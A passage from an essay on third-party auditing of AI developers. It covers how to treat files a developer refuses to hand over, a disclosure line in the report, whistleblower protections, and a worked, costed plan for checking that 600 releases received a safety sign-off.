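Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, and cite the rules for financial audits as a precedent. Those rules are milder than an adverse inference. Under ISA 705, the international standard, an accountant who can't get enough evidence may qualify the opinion, or give no opinion if the gap could affect the accounts widely, but doesn't conclude that the missing records were false.

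An AI auditor could apply the same idea to individual files. If the developer has a good reason to withhold a file, such as legal privilege, the auditor excludes it and narrows the finding. If the reason is poor, the auditor counts the file as a failure. If they disagree about the reason, an arbitrator both accepted in advance reads the file and decides within a few days. The auditor should also report how many files it excluded, because otherwise a developer could withhold unfavorable files by sending them through its lawyers and claiming privilege.

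The developer should agree to this rule before anyone draws a file. It then knows the penalty for refusing and can't later complain that the auditor invented it out of annoyance.

Brundage and colleagues list what an audit report should contain, including exclusions and the reasons for them, such as denied access. Their list has no separate entry for the notice period or the rule for selecting files. Both would fit on one line, for example: "Notice of visit, 14 days; notice of files, none; files drawn at random by the auditor from a list of 600; files refused, two." Such a line would reveal no trade secrets and would let customers see which developers insist on choosing their own files.

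Staff need a way to tell the auditor about missing records without risking their jobs. The auditor can provide an address outside the company's systems, and the developer can promise in writing not to punish anyone for using it. The promise should override confidentiality terms in employment contracts, at least for what staff tell the auditor. If the auditor also picks most interviewees at random, colleagues can't tell who asked to be interviewed. Some tips will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so the auditor should use a tip to decide where to look, then rely on the records it leads to. Brundage and colleagues also propose paying people who reveal hidden computing, but only at AAL-4.

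### A worked plan

Suppose a developer expects to make 600 releases in 2027, and its policy requires a safety reviewer to approve each one before it goes live. In December 2026 it hires four auditors to check whether it follows this policy. The contract tells the developer the subject, the period, the week of the main visit in January 2028 and the rule on refusals. It also says there will be two short-notice days, but the auditors withhold their dates, the names of most interviewees and the files they will read.

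From 1 January 2027, the developer stores a copy of its release records every night and sends the auditors a hash of it. If someone fills in a missing sign-off in December, the records will no longer match the earlier copies.

The first short-notice day is on a random date in 2027. At nine in the morning, two auditors ask to meet the reviewers who signed off that week's releases and see what they tested. This gives the auditors some idea of whether a sign-off involves an actual review, which they couldn't learn from the form alone. The second day is on a random date in the six months after the report, when the auditors check whether the reviews have continued.

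In January 2028 the auditors match the release list against the deployment servers' log. They also find 60 releases in outside bills and user complaints and check that each is on the list. They then use a public random number to select 100 files, and a second audit firm rereads 20 of them.

| Step | Who chooses | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, vetting and accounts | Both sides | 10 |
| Checking that the list is complete | Auditors choose the outside events | 12 |
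| Drawing and retrieving 100 files | Public random number | 4 |
| Reading the files, about 1.5 hours each | – | 20 |
| Rereading 20 files | Second firm | 4 |
| Interviewing 15 staff | Ten at random, five chosen by the auditors | 8 |
| Two short-notice days, with preparation and notes | Random dates | 6 |
| Following up surprises | Auditors | 10 |
| Report, corrections and disputes | Auditors; arbitrator if needed | 12 |
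| Total | | 86 |

The audit would take an estimated 86 days and, at an assumed $4,000 a day, cost $344,000. The completeness check, random draw, rereading and short-notice days account for an estimated 26 of those days, or $104,000. An auditor who checked several claims at once could spread some of that cost across the claims. The developer's staff would also spend time finding files and answering questions.

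Announcing the subject a year ahead may lead managers to take people away from other safety work to make sure that every release gets a sign-off. The finding about sign-offs would still be correct, but it wouldn't be a reliable sign of how the company handles everything else.

If all 100 files contain a sign-off from before the release, the report could defend this sentence:

> "We drew 100 of the 600 releases on the company's 2027 deployment log at random and did not tell the company in advance which ones. All 100 had a safety sign-off dated before release, so we are 95% confident that at least 584 of the 600 had one."

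If the list includes all 60 releases from the outside evidence, the report should add that the list could still be missing up to about 5% of such releases. If the developer refuses without good reason to hand over two of the 100 files, the auditors count both as failures, and the 584 in the sentence becomes 566.
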